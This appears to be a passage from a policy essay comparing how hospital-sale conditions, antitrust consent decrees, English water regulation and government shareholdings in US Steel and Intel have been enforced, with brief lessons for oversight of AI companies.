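In 2021 Rhode Island's attorney general, Peter Neronha, reviewed a change of ownership at Prospect Medical Holdings, which ran two hospitals in the state and whose private equity owner wanted to leave. He required that $80 million be set aside in escrow, held by a third party for the hospitals' benefit. He still had to sue in 2023 over unpaid suppliers, and Prospect filed for bankruptcy in January 2025, when both hospitals were still open. The escrow could not make Prospect solvent, but it kept some money out of the owners' reach.

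Suppose a bankrupt company owes the public $80 million for broken promises and pays ordinary creditors five cents on the dollar. The public would receive $4 million, probably after years of litigation. If the $80 million were in escrow, the public would receive all of it at once. For a hospital that loses $20 million a year, $4 million would cover about ten weeks of operation, and $80 million would cover four years.

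Bankruptcy can also remove the conditions themselves. In certain circumstances, federal law lets a bankrupt company sell property "free and clear" of other parties' interests, so that buyers pay more and creditors recover more. In California, the question was whether an attorney general's conditions count as such an interest.

In 2015 Kamala Harris, then California's attorney general, approved new management for six struggling Catholic hospitals, later called Verity, on conditions that included keeping hospitals open for up to ten years. Verity went bankrupt in August 2018. That December a judge allowed it to sell two hospitals to Santa Clara County free of Harris's conditions, over the objections of a later attorney general, Xavier Becerra. In 2019 the judge also ruled against conditions that Becerra wanted to place on the sale of the other four.

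Even after the second ruling, the buyer never completed the purchase, and St. Vincent Medical Center in Los Angeles closed in January 2020. Removing conditions can make a hospital easier to sell but doesn't guarantee a buyer. Strict conditions can also drive buyers away. Before Harris approved the 2015 deal, another company, Prime Healthcare, had abandoned its purchase of the same hospitals because of the conditions she set.

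### How typical these failures are

All four cases are well known because they went badly, so they cannot show how often buyers break their promises. A broader study by Karen Joynt and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2014) compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. The converted hospitals' finances improved, and the study found no difference in death rates or in the share of poor patients they treated.

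That study did not examine whether conditions made a difference. The converted hospitals may have done acceptably because attorneys general set good terms, or because most buyers would have behaved similarly without them. A useful test would compare hospitals sold with and without conditions, then check how each group fared after the conditions expired. Few states gather the necessary records. Brookings found that only Oregon routinely evaluates hospitals after a sale, reviewing them three times in the first five years.

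Standard quality data might not show that a hospital is in trouble. On the federal measures that Brookings examined, Steward's hospitals looked close to average until the bankruptcy. The warning signs were in inspections prompted by complaints and in lawsuits by unpaid suppliers, which rose from nine in 2022 to nearly 60 in 2023.

### Conditions for an owner that may fail or leave

Steward's agreements required any new owner to take on the unexpired promises. The clause gave little protection because it applied only if someone bought control of the company, and most of the promises had expired by the time Cerberus left. The landlord bought the buildings without taking on a duty to keep hospitals in them. A stronger clause would cover sales of essential property as well as sales of the company, and the state could record the duty against the land so that any buyer would know of it. After the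 Verity rulings, however, an attorney general cannot assume that even a recorded duty would survive bankruptcy, so money in escrow is safer.

The terms should also end at different times, with monitoring last. Steward's sale ban expired first, then its promise to keep the hospitals open expired together with the monitoring, so officials stopped watching just as the company became free to close them. Monitoring costs little compared with the other duties. At the rate of $1.5 million for five years, another 15 years of monitoring in Massachusetts would have cost $4.5 million before inflation, or about 1% of what Steward paid for the hospitals.

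That price comparison also suggests which conditions an attorney general should seek first when a buyer will accept only some of them. Coakley could not have demanded every protection without risking the sale, and she believed that at least one hospital would probably close if it fell through. Longer monitoring would have cost Steward far less than a longer promise to run unprofitable hospitals. It would have required someone in the attorney general's office to examine Steward's finances while the state still had time to change its laws, though it would not have stopped the 2016 property sale by itself.

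## Consent decrees against AT&T, Live Nation and Facebook

A consent decree is already a court order, so a company that disobeys it risks punishment for contempt. A state that thinks a hospital buyer has broken its promises must first win such an order. AT&T, the concert company Live Nation and Facebook have all spent years under consent orders, and the results differed largely because of what each order required.

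Some conditions end once a company has met them, for instance by selling a subsidiary. Others continue, such as a promise not to threaten customers. The company has to keep that promise in every negotiation, and someone has to detect any violations.

### AT&T gives away its patents

In 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T, whose Bell System controlled 98% of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of its local ones. Bell's local telephone companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's own manufacturer. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies.

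The government got much less than it had sought. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler et al., 2017) describes how the Defense Department, which relied on Bell's laboratories for military research, lobbied against breaking up the company. After Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, AT&T pressed for a dismissal, and his attorney general invited it to suggest concessions "with no real injury." AT&T offered to license its patents. The decree of January 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric and imposed two main conditions. AT&T had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who applied, and it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

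The patent condition needed little supervision, because the decree covered every patent issued before a fixed date and set the royalty at zero. AT&T seems to have limited the condition's effect by delaying some patents past the cutoff, after which they could still earn royalties. From early 1955, Bell's pending patents began to take longer to be issued than similar ones from other companies.

To measure the effect of the free licenses, Watzinger and colleagues counted how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's old ones. They matched 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, technology class and number of citations before 1949. Both groups gained citations at about the same rate until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, each Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year, 17% more than the 0.115 expected from the matched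 patents. Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the gain.

The result is more convincing because General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which the decree excluded from the free licenses, did not start citing Bell's patents more. They were excluded because they already had licensing agreements with Bell. If Bell's technologies had simply become more popular, these companies' citations should have risen too. Citations are still a rough measure of innovation, partly because patent examiners add some of them. Watzinger and colleagues valued the extra inventions at up to $5.7 billion, but that assumes none of them would have existed without the licenses.

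All the gain came from outside telecommunications. A rival could now use Bell's patents to make a telephone, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so AT&T could obey the decree and keep its monopoly. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit," which was fair for the telephone market but too harsh overall. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, later credited the lawsuit with helping the commercial semiconductor industry get started.

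### The break-up and Judge Greene

The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974, after competitors complained that the company would not connect their equipment or long-distance calls to its local networks. AT&T turned to Congress for relief, promoting a "Bell bill" that, according to the website History of Computer Communications, was meant to restore the protected position it had held before competitors arrived. Congress did not pass the bill.

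The trial began in 1981. The Defense Department again wanted a settlement, as did the Reagan administration, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused, according to Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*. In January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent "Baby Bells" two years later. AT&T was at least as powerful as it had been in the 1950s, and its government allies made much the same argument, so the first case must have ended so gently partly because of who ran it, not just because of AT&T's influence.

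The break-up removed the incentive for the conduct the department had complained about. Once the Baby Bells no longer shared in Western Electric's profits, they turned to other suppliers. Western Electric's share of their equipment purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, without anyone having to inspect those purchases.

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with patenting in similar ones where it had not. After the break-up, inventors in Bell's fields filed 19% more patents a year than would be expected from the comparison (95% confidence interval: 7% to 31%). Bell's own patenting fell by about 24%, but the number of its important patents did not fall. Research spending also rose across the industry, so companies were probably inventing more, not just patenting more of their inventions.

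The 19% figure measures new patents and the 17% figure for the 1956 decree measures citations to old ones, so the two do not show which decree did more for innovation. A more informative difference is that separating the companies increased innovation in telecommunications, while making patents free had no measurable effect there.

The 1982 decree also contained continuing conditions, which took much more work to administer. The Baby Bells had to give every long-distance company equal access to their networks. They could not sell long-distance service, make telephone equipment or offer information services. Judge Harold Greene could let a Baby Bell enter one of these businesses if it showed there was no substantial possibility that it could use its local monopoly to impede competition there. Greene handled these requests for twelve years, and some took years to decide.

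Greene's supervision did protect the conditions from a change of policy. In 1987 the Justice Department, still under Reagan, asked him to lift many of the restrictions it had obtained five years earlier. He kept the bans on long distance and manufacturing, but lifted the ban on information services in 1991 after an appeals court told him to reconsider it.

The Baby Bells also asked Congress for relief. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Antitrust Reform Act of 1992* (1992) describes a bill that would have let them apply to the US attorney general instead. Congress replaced the decree with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, under which a Baby Bell could sell long-distance service to its local customers once it had opened its local network to competitors. The act ended Greene's role and made access to the long-distance market a reward for letting competitors in, so the companies had a reason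 to comply besides the risk of getting caught.

### Live Nation's promise not to retaliate

In 2010 the Justice Department allowed Live Nation, the largest concert promoter in the United States, to merge with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. The merged company had to sell a smaller ticketing business, Paciolan, and license its ticketing software to a competitor, AEG. The consent decree barred the company for ten years from withholding concerts from venues to make them use Ticketmaster, or retaliating against venues that chose another ticket seller.

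Live Nation soon sold Paciolan, so that condition needed no further monitoring. The software license achieved little, because AEG built its own ticketing service with a different partner. The ban on retaliation caused the most trouble. In December 2019, about seven months before the decree was due to expire, the Justice Department accused Live Nation of violating it repeatedly over several years. Live Nation denied this.

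The delay is understandable, since a threat may be one remark in a telephone call, and Live Nation can usually give another reason for sending a tour elsewhere. The venue knows what happened, but it may lose more concerts if it complains. Fire-alarm oversight works badly when the victims depend on the company for business.

In January 2020 the court extended Live Nation's decree to the end of 2025. The extended decree added an independent monitor and a $1 million penalty for each violation. The monitor made violations more likely to be detected, but the penalty was small for a company with more than $11 billion in revenue. If the chance of detection was 20%, the expected penalty was $200,000, and threatening a venue would pay whenever the resulting contract was worth more than that. A threat that won a $5 million contract would pay even if detection were certain.

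The department concluded that better supervision was not enough. In May 2024 it joined a group of states in suing Live Nation under general antitrust law, and they asked the court to separate it from Ticketmaster. The federal government then changed its mind. Houghton (2026), in *Live Nation Legal Tracker*, reports that on March 9, 2026, one week into the trial, the department agreed to let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. In return, the company would:

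- accept eight more years of the ban on retaliation
- sell 13 concert venues
- limit new exclusive ticketing contracts to four years
- cap Ticketmaster's main service fee at 15% in the amphitheaters it owns.

Live Nation could finish selling the venues, but much of the rest of the deal depends on the same kind of supervision that the department had found inadequate two years earlier. Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports the department's argument that the deal would help artists and venues much faster than anything the states could win. The department may be right about speed, since the trial on the states' proposed remedies will begin in February 2027 at the earliest and appeals could delay a break-up into 2028.

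Thirty-three states and Washington, D.C., rejected the federal settlement and continued the trial. On April 15 the jury found that Live Nation had illegally monopolized ticketing for major concert venues and that fans had overpaid by an average of $1.72 per ticket. Live Nation has asked Judge Arun Subramanian to overturn the verdict, arguing that the states did not prove economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury (Houghton, *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict*, 2026). As of late November, he had not ruled on that request or on the settlement.

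The judge can reject the settlement under the Tunney Act, a 1974 law that requires judges to decide whether federal antitrust settlements serve the public interest. The act also requires companies to disclose their contacts with the government about a settlement. In October Live Nation disclosed White House contacts that it had not previously reported, including a February phone call between President Trump and its chief executive, Michael Rapino. Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With DOJ's Live Nation Deal* reported in July that state attorneys general from both parties had asked to see details of the negotiations.

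The timing suggests influence, since the department took the case to trial and settled within weeks of the call. But a record of the call doesn't show what the two men said or whether the department would have settled anyway. Techdirt's *More Details Emerge On How Trump Cronyism Ruined The Attempt* (2026) nonetheless blames political favoritism, and Balls and Strikes' *Donald Trump Really Wanted Your Concert Tickets to Be More Expensive* (2026) says the president stepped in to help the company.

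Congress uncovered the attorney general's friendly negotiations in AT&T's first case only after the decree was in force, but the states and the public learned of the White House contacts in Live Nation's case before the judge had ruled. The Tunney Act does not cover orders that the FTC issues itself, such as the one it lifted for Rytr, or agreements with a state attorney general, such as OpenAI's.

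The states' own right to sue also protected the case, because the federal government could give up only its own claims. OpenAI's agreement with California has only one public party, and nobody else can enforce it if the state stops doing so.

### Why Facebook's assessors missed the problem

The FTC's 2012 order against Facebook followed accusations that the company had shared information its users thought was private. For 20 years, the order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to run a privacy program. Facebook also had to hire an outside assessor to report on the program every two years. It chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC.

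Meanwhile, a quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never installed it but were friends of someone who had. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The Guardian reported part of the story in December 2015. Yet PwC, assessing the two years to February 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. The FTC opened an investigation in March 2018, after much fuller press reports. In July 2019 it accused Facebook of violating the 2012 order, and Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue.

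PwC's task explains much of the failure. The order required it to assess whether Facebook had reasonable privacy controls and whether they operated, but not to investigate whether the company kept its promises to users. PwC may also have wanted to keep Facebook as a client. Field experiments have tested how much such incentives matter, but no public evidence shows that PwC softened its findings for this reason.

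Suppose one control requires every app developer to accept Facebook's data rules. An assessor can confirm that developers accepted the rules and mark the control as passed, even if some are selling the data. An assessor who also relies on managers to describe the program will hear little about incidents that they consider closed or would rather not discuss. If the FTC had chosen and paid PwC but given it the same instructions, PwC might have missed the same problem.

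Even after the scandal, outsiders learned little about what other apps had done with users' data. In a brief to Massachusetts' highest court, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media (2020) said the public still did not know how effective Facebook's own investigation of app developers had been. The state's attorney general had to go to court to get information from that investigation.

The FTC's 2020 version of the order still had Facebook pay its assessor, but it required the FTC to approve Facebook's choice and the assessor to gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on managers' statements. These changes seem to have helped, because the FTC said in 2023 that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy program. The new instructions may not be the only reason for the improvement, since the second assessor started work after a worldwide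 scandal, when firms were especially wary of missing a problem.

OpenAI's agreement with four outside evaluators resembles Facebook's first arrangement in that the company chose the evaluators and designed the program. The evaluators have more technical skill than an accounting firm, but the same problem could arise if OpenAI decides which systems they examine or which questions they ask.

### Who may change Facebook's order

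In 2023 the FTC tried to tighten the order again. It alleged that the company, by then called Meta, lacked an effective privacy program (D.C. Circuit, 2024). Its proposal included a ban on selling information about minors for targeted advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Revives Facebook Challenge to FTC Settlement Revision* (2025). Meta denied violating any law and argued that no public interest justified reopening the order.

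More than three and a half years later, Meta and the FTC are still arguing about who has the power to change their 2020 settlement. Meta says that only the court that approved it can do so. The FTC decided that it had the authority itself, and its incoming Republican chairman agreed, according to MLex's *US FTC says it has authority to modify Meta 2020 privacy settlement*. In May 2025 an appeals court let Meta pursue its challenge. The Trump administration opposed Meta in court in April 2026, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* describes a hearing at which Meta's lawyer repeated the company's argument.

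The FTC's attempt has therefore survived a change of government, which suggests that a deregulating administration does not always drop its predecessor's cases. But the delay has given Meta much of what it wanted, because the new limits on minors' data have not taken effect.

If only a court can change the order, as Meta argues, the FTC cannot tighten it alone. It also cannot release Meta alone, which could help the public. In September 2026, the FTC and TikTok proposed a settlement that would have canceled an earlier consent decree on children's privacy, but the judge refused to approve it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026). The social network X is instead asking the FTC itself to release it from a 2022 privacy order. Budington (2026), in *EFF and Allies*, argues that changing its name from Twitter should not free X from the order.

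The largest financial consequence of the Cambridge Analytica affair came from a state lawsuit rather than the FTC order. In October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion after a jury found that it had deceived users about privacy and content, according to the Associated Press' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion over Cambridge Analytica breach* (2026). New Mexico is one of the less populous states, yet the award is five times the FTC's penalty. As in California's suit against OpenAI, the state relied on general consumer protection law, which does not expire or need renegotiating. But the judgment came more than eight years after the scandal broke, too late to do much for the people whose data the app took.

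### Detection, delay and remedy

| | AT&T | Live Nation | Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could see the problem | Competitors that Bell shut out | Venues that received threats | Mostly the company and app developers |
| Why it lasted | The 1956 decree did not forbid it | Venues had reason to stay quiet | Assessors checked procedures |
| Time until the government acted | 18 years, from the 1956 decree to the second lawsuit | More than 9 years, from the decree to the accusation | 7 years, from the order to the penalty |
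| First response | A suit to break up the company | A longer decree, a monitor and $1 million fines | A $5 billion penalty and a stricter order |
| Position in December 2026 | Break-up completed in 1984 | A jury verdict, with remedies undecided | A dispute over who may change the order |

AT&T's problem was the easiest of the three to see and took the longest to fix, so detecting a problem is not enough to fix it. Competitors knew that AT&T was shutting them out, but the 1956 decree gave them free patents instead of access to customers. A monitor would not have helped, because AT&T was not breaking the decree. The Live Nation and Facebook orders did prohibit the harmful conduct, but the government learned of the violations late.

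The FTC's $5 billion penalty against Facebook was 5,000 times the fine for one Live Nation violation, yet within four years the FTC again accused Facebook of breaking its order. The 1984 break-up of AT&T worked better because it removed the Baby Bells' reason to favor Western Electric. These three cases are prominent but not a representative sample. A break-up is also possible only when the harm comes from owning two businesses together, so it can't remove an AI company's incentive to skip a safety test.

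Promises to test AI models most closely resemble Facebook's order, because outsiders can rarely see a breach of either. Such promises need an assessor who can look for breaches as well as check that a procedure exists.

### Whether long decrees outlive their purpose

A decree that lasts too long can do harm. As the market changes, its conditions may burden the company without protecting anyone, or they may protect the company's competitors. The Justice Department has accepted part of this objection. Before 1979 its antitrust decrees usually had no end date, and since then nearly all have had ten-year limits. It later asked courts to end many of the old ones. One filing covered judgments between 36 and 107 years old, and none of the public comments on it supported keeping them. In *United States v. Paramount Pictures, Inc* (Torres, 2020), a judge ended decrees that had regulated the film industry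 for about 70 years.

The AT&T decrees lasted long enough to test the objection, and the result differs by condition. The free patent licenses could not outlive their purpose, because patents expire. The extra citations had faded by about 1960, when the average Bell patent in the study expired.

The 1956 rule that confined AT&T to telecommunications is harder to judge. Until the 1982 decree lifted it, the rule kept one of the world's best research organizations from selling computers. That may have hurt customers by keeping out a strong competitor. But it also meant that small companies using Bell's transistor patents did not have to compete with Bell, which may partly explain why small companies gained so much. Because the rule and the licenses began together, Watzinger and colleagues' figures cannot separate the effects of the two.

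The break-up left no ban on competition that could become outdated, but it was not permanent. Southwestern Bell, one of the seven Baby Bells, bought three of the others, and in 2005 it bought AT&T itself and took its name. By then mobile and cable networks offered many customers another way to make calls, so the original danger had shrunk. Still, even after a company has fulfilled a one-time condition, later officials can undo it by approving mergers.

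The ban on long-distance service is the best support for the objection. Spulber (1995) argued in *Deregulating Telecommunications* that changes in technology and markets had invalidated the reasons for such restrictions. The ban protected the existing long-distance companies, including AT&T, the original defendant. William McGowan, whose company MCI competed with AT&T in long distance, defended the break-up's principles. In *Policy Directions for the Future* (McGowan, Sikes and Nelson), he complained that many people had forgotten the reasons for separating regulated monopolies from competitive businesses.

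McGowan had an obvious interest in keeping the Baby Bells out, but his argument had merit. In 1996 most households still had only one local telephone company, so the monopoly that had justified the ban was largely intact. The ban still had a purpose, but it had become a poor way to serve that purpose because it gave the Baby Bells no clear route to release.

Congress ended the ban for each Baby Bell when it met a test, rather than on a fixed date. This avoids the mistake in Steward's hospital agreement, where monitoring stopped on schedule while the company was still losing money. It also lets officials end a condition that is no longer needed. The weakness is that officials must decide whether a company has passed while the company presses them to approve it. The FCC initially resisted this pressure, rejecting the first applications and approving none until December 1999, nearly four years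 after the act passed.

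## Comparison with permanent regulators and public shareholdings

The FCC, a permanent regulator, was still there to judge whether each Baby Bell had met Congress's test. Most conditions on AI companies and hospitals have had neither a permanent regulator to oversee them nor a state shareholding in the company. England's water companies, by contrast, have had a permanent regulator since 1989. In 2025 the US government took a special share in US Steel and ordinary shares in the chipmaker Intel.

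### England's water regulators

In 1989 Margaret Thatcher's government sold ten regional water and sewage monopolies in England and Wales to private investors. Each company holds a license that the government can normally end only by giving 25 years' notice. Two permanent bodies supervise the companies in England. Ofwat, the economic regulator, limits customers' bills, enforces the licenses and can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover. The Environment Agency issues permits that limit pollution and prosecutes companies that break them.

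These powers go well beyond those the OpenAI agreement gives California's attorney general. Yet in July 2025 ministers told Parliament that the system was broken and failing customers and the environment (UK Parliament, *Independent Water Commission*, 2025).

One reason is that the regulators depend on the companies for much of their evidence. Since about 2010 the companies have taken and tested most of the samples that show whether their treated sewage meets the legal limits. They also run the monitors that record when storm overflows release untreated sewage.

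Southern Water abused this system for years. In 2019 Ofwat found that the company's staff had manipulated the sampling, sometimes by removing sewage from a plant in tankers so that there was nothing to test. Southern agreed to pay £126 million, mostly as rebates to customers, and in 2021 a court fined it £90 million for illegal discharges.

The regulators had the legal power to check for themselves, but the government cut the Environment Agency's grant for environmental protection by more than half during the 2010s. This left the agency with less money for inspections. In December 2024 another watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, concluded that the agency, Ofwat and the environment department had all failed to apply the law on sewage overflows properly. It found that Ofwat had neglected a duty to issue enforcement orders.

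None of this proves capture, because ministers and Ofwat also wanted to keep bills low, and low bills left the companies less money to spend on pipes and treatment plants.

### Debt and dividends at Thames Water

Thames Water, the largest of the companies, had no debt when the government sold it. Investors led by the Australian bank Macquarie took large dividends and sold their last shares in 2017, by which time the company owed more than £10 billion. By October 2025 the debt was nearly £20 billion, according to MyFinanceReporter's *Thames Water Creditors Propose Enhanced £1 Billion Rescue Package* (2025).

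Ofwat long regarded borrowing as a matter for the companies and their investors. Until a 2021 law changed the rules, it could rewrite a license only if the company agreed or the competition authority backed the change, so a limit on debt was slow to obtain but not impossible.

In 2023 Ofwat used its new power to require that dividends reflect a company's performance. In May 2025 it fined Thames £122.7 million, including £18.2 million for dividends that broke this rule. The rest, for sewage failures, was about 9% of the relevant turnover, close to the legal maximum. By then Thames was so short of cash that Ofwat let it postpone most of the payment.

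Fines for poor performance leave a company less money to improve, which Parliament's environment committee calls a "doom loop." Thames Water will probably incur more than £900 million in penalties over five years, according to the EFRA Committee's *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026). Penalties deter a company that can pay them, but Thames's shareholders had already refused to invest more.

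The last resort is special administration, in which the High Court appoints someone to run the company while the government looks for new owners. In principle, ministers and Ofwat can apply for it when a company fails to carry out its basic functions. The EFRA Committee found the law so vague that an application based on poor performance alone would risk a legal battle. Insolvency is therefore the only credible route, so a company that pays its lenders can perform badly for years without being put into special administration.

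| Failure | Weak powers or weak use? |
|---|---|
| Thames borrowed heavily | Both. License changes were hard to impose, and Ofwat chose not to limit debt |
| Southern manipulated its samples for years | Mostly weak use. Regulators could inspect but relied on company data |
| Overflows broke the law without enforcement orders | Weak use, according to the Office for Environmental Protection |
| Thames kept its license despite persistent failures | Mostly weak powers. The law on special administration is unclear |
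| Creditors gained control of Thames without the usual checks on owners | Weak powers. The checks cover shareholders only |

Ofwat placed Thames Water under closer supervision in 2024, after the shareholders had withdrawn. This let the regulator challenge the company's business plans but did not change how the company was run. The EFRA Committee concluded that such supervision begins too late.

### A regulator awaiting abolition

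The July 2025 review, led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, made 88 recommendations. Ministers immediately agreed to replace Ofwat with a single water regulator, according to CMS's *A change in course for the water industry*, and promised to end self-monitoring by water companies. Gill and Haile, in *Water reform*, called the plan ambitious but warned that carrying it out would be "no mean feat."

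More than 16 months later, Ofwat still has to decide the future of Thames. On December 1, 2026, the company's senior creditors, organized as London & Valley Water, offered £3.5 billion in new equity and agreed to write off £6.4 billion of debt (Reuters, *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid*, 2026). Thames's board supports the plan, but Ofwat had not decided by the next day (Wraight, *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat*, 2026). The creditors have also agreed to postpone debts due in 2027 until March 2028, and a court hearing is set for January 13 (Wraight, *Thames Water signs support deal with creditors holding over £12bn*, 2026).

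Thames Water's creditors have asked for relief from fines. Cunliffe's review suggested that a failing company might need such relief to recover, but the EFRA Committee rejected the idea as a reward for failure. More fines will not repair Thames's pipes, but if Thames escapes them, the owners of other water companies will have less reason to fear them. Laffont and Tirole identified the same problem with contracts that both sides expect to renegotiate.

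To make their promises more credible, the creditors have offered the government a golden share, which carries a veto over certain decisions. They say it would let ministers enforce "the binding undertakings" of the new owners. After privatization, the government could block takeovers of the water companies through simpler golden shares, but it let them lapse after five years.

### The golden share in US Steel

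The US government obtained its first golden share in June 2025, when President Trump let Nippon Steel of Japan buy US Steel for $14.1 billion. President Biden had blocked the sale on national security grounds but expressly allowed later presidents to revisit his decision. Nippon promised to keep US Steel's headquarters in the United States and invest $11 billion in the company.

Nippon wanted the government's special rights to expire after three or four years, but officials insisted on making them permanent, according to The Spokesman-Review. The government holds a single share and can appoint one independent director. US Steel's charter lists nearly a dozen actions that require the consent of the president or his representative. They include:

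- reducing Nippon's promised investment
- closing or idling plants
- moving jobs or production abroad
- moving the headquarters or changing the company's name
- buying competing businesses.

These rights pass to federal agencies under later presidents, according to The Republic's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*.

The government used its new leverage within three months. In early September 2025, US Steel told the 800 workers at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, that production would stop in November. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to keep paying them. The company reversed its decision about two weeks later, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick intervened. Many reports called this a veto, but Transport Topics quoted the White House as saying it had acted "with the threat" of one. No formal veto appears to be on record.

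The deal already required the plant to operate until 2027, according to CBT News' *Trump invokes ‘golden share’, blocks US Steel Granite City plant closure*. The golden share helped enforce that condition in about two weeks, whereas North Carolina's suit over Mission Hospital has lasted three years without a trial. The difference is partly that HCA could cut services and wait for the state to sue, while US Steel needed permission before it could close a plant.

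A consent right like this also makes breaches easier to detect, at least for large, visible decisions such as closing a steelworks, which a company cannot do secretly. A golden share in an AI company would therefore work better for product releases than for conduct inside a laboratory, where the company could secretly skip a safety test.

The share's main weakness is that the official who holds the veto can choose not to use it. A president who wants fewer restrictions can approve a closure without repealing anything, and the public may not learn why, because the full national security agreement is confidential. Each approval can therefore weaken a permanent right. The unsigned *Harvard Law Review* comment *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation* describes this flexibility as an advantage, because the company can explain why circumstances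 have changed and ask for consent.

The union's experience illustrates both views. The United Steelworkers opposed the sale, but labor experts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026) said the share could strengthen the union's position in contract talks because it already protects some jobs. But the share does not stop the company from moving work to non-union plants in the United States, one of the union's main fears. One labor law professor called the share "a wild card" under a president without a firm commitment to unions.

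A veto also does not make a plant profitable. Keeping Granite City open may cost US Steel money it would rather spend on modern equipment. If the losses grow, a later administration could face the same choice Massachusetts did over Quincy's hospital, where the attorney general gave up a promise that had become very expensive to keep.

### What the government gave up for its Intel shares

In November 2024 the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.865 billion in conditional grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. In August 2025 the Trump administration released the unpaid $5.7 billion, along with $3.2 billion promised for a separate military program, in exchange for 433.3 million shares. Intel (2025) put the government's stake at 9.9%.

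The government also released Intel from many of the conditions. The table compares the grant terms before and after the change, based on Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025).

| Condition in the 2024 grant | After August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Intel shares a project's cash flow above a set level with the government | Deleted |
| Intel meets project milestones before it receives money | Deleted |
| Intel follows the reporting rules in the agreement | Deleted |
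| Intel follows workforce policies that go beyond the law | Deleted |
| Intel repays money if it does not complete its projects on time | Kept, with a new definition of completion |
| Intel does not spend the grants on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Intel limits its expansion and joint research in certain foreign countries | Kept |

Intel announced that the profit-sharing and clawback (repayment) terms attached to money it had already received would be "eliminated." The signed amendment deleted profit-sharing but kept a clawback for unfinished projects. It also redefined completion so that all the projects count as complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs across them, and Intel certified that it had already spent that much. The clawback therefore probably has nothing left to apply to.

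The amendment also lets Intel move grant money between projects, as long as no project receives more than $3 billion. The original agreement awarded $1.5 billion for Intel's project in Ohio, for example, and the company may now spend that money in another state.

In return, the government received very little control over Intel. It has no board seat and no special right to information. According to Intel's August 25 *Form 8-K* (2025), the government must normally vote for the board's nominees and proposals, except when a vote concerns a breach of the share agreement or could seriously damage its relationship with Intel. An ordinary investor with the same stake could vote against management.

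One part of the deal does protect a public purpose. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business (which makes chips for other companies) falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. According to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026), the government held 433.3 million shares worth about $24 billion in early November 2026, or about $55 a share. At that price, using the right would gain the government about $8.5 billion at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. Unlike a fine, this penalty does not require the government to prove that anyone acted wrongly. But it applies only if Intel loses control of the foundry business, so Intel could keep the business and stop building factories without triggering it.

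The government had leverage when it accepted these terms. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents in which a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel against "thinking that this is a negotiation." Intel's board found the proposed economic terms unattractive but approved a deal two days later. A shareholder has sued the board and the department, alleging extortion. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate payment of the grants. A judge will hear the case on December 10.

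Officials used their leverage to obtain shares rather than firmer promises about factories. This could still be a good bargain for taxpayers, since the shares were worth far more in November than the $8.9 billion the government released for them. But their value had fallen from about $61 billion in June, so the gain is far from secure. The state has been free to sell its stake through public offerings since August 2026, although it cannot easily recover the conditions it gave up.

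### Proposals for public stakes in AI companies

*Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that Trump said in June 2026 the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. One proposal would have OpenAI donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund," and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) described an idea from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that each leading AI company contribute 5% of its shares. *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that the two had not discussed a stake by early July.

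The main argument for these stakes is that the public should share in the wealth AI creates. Trump said this would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). The argument is strongest if AI reduces income from work and increases the value of a few companies. But it is an argument for sharing profits, which a fund with no votes or right to information could do without making any company safer.

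The main objection to public shareholdings is that they give the government a financial reason to regulate the company lightly. Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and a new safety rule would reduce its value by 10%. A government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion. It should still adopt the rule if doing so would prevent $200 billion in harm to the public. But the $5 billion loss would appear in its accounts at once, while the harm might never be traced to the lack of a rule.

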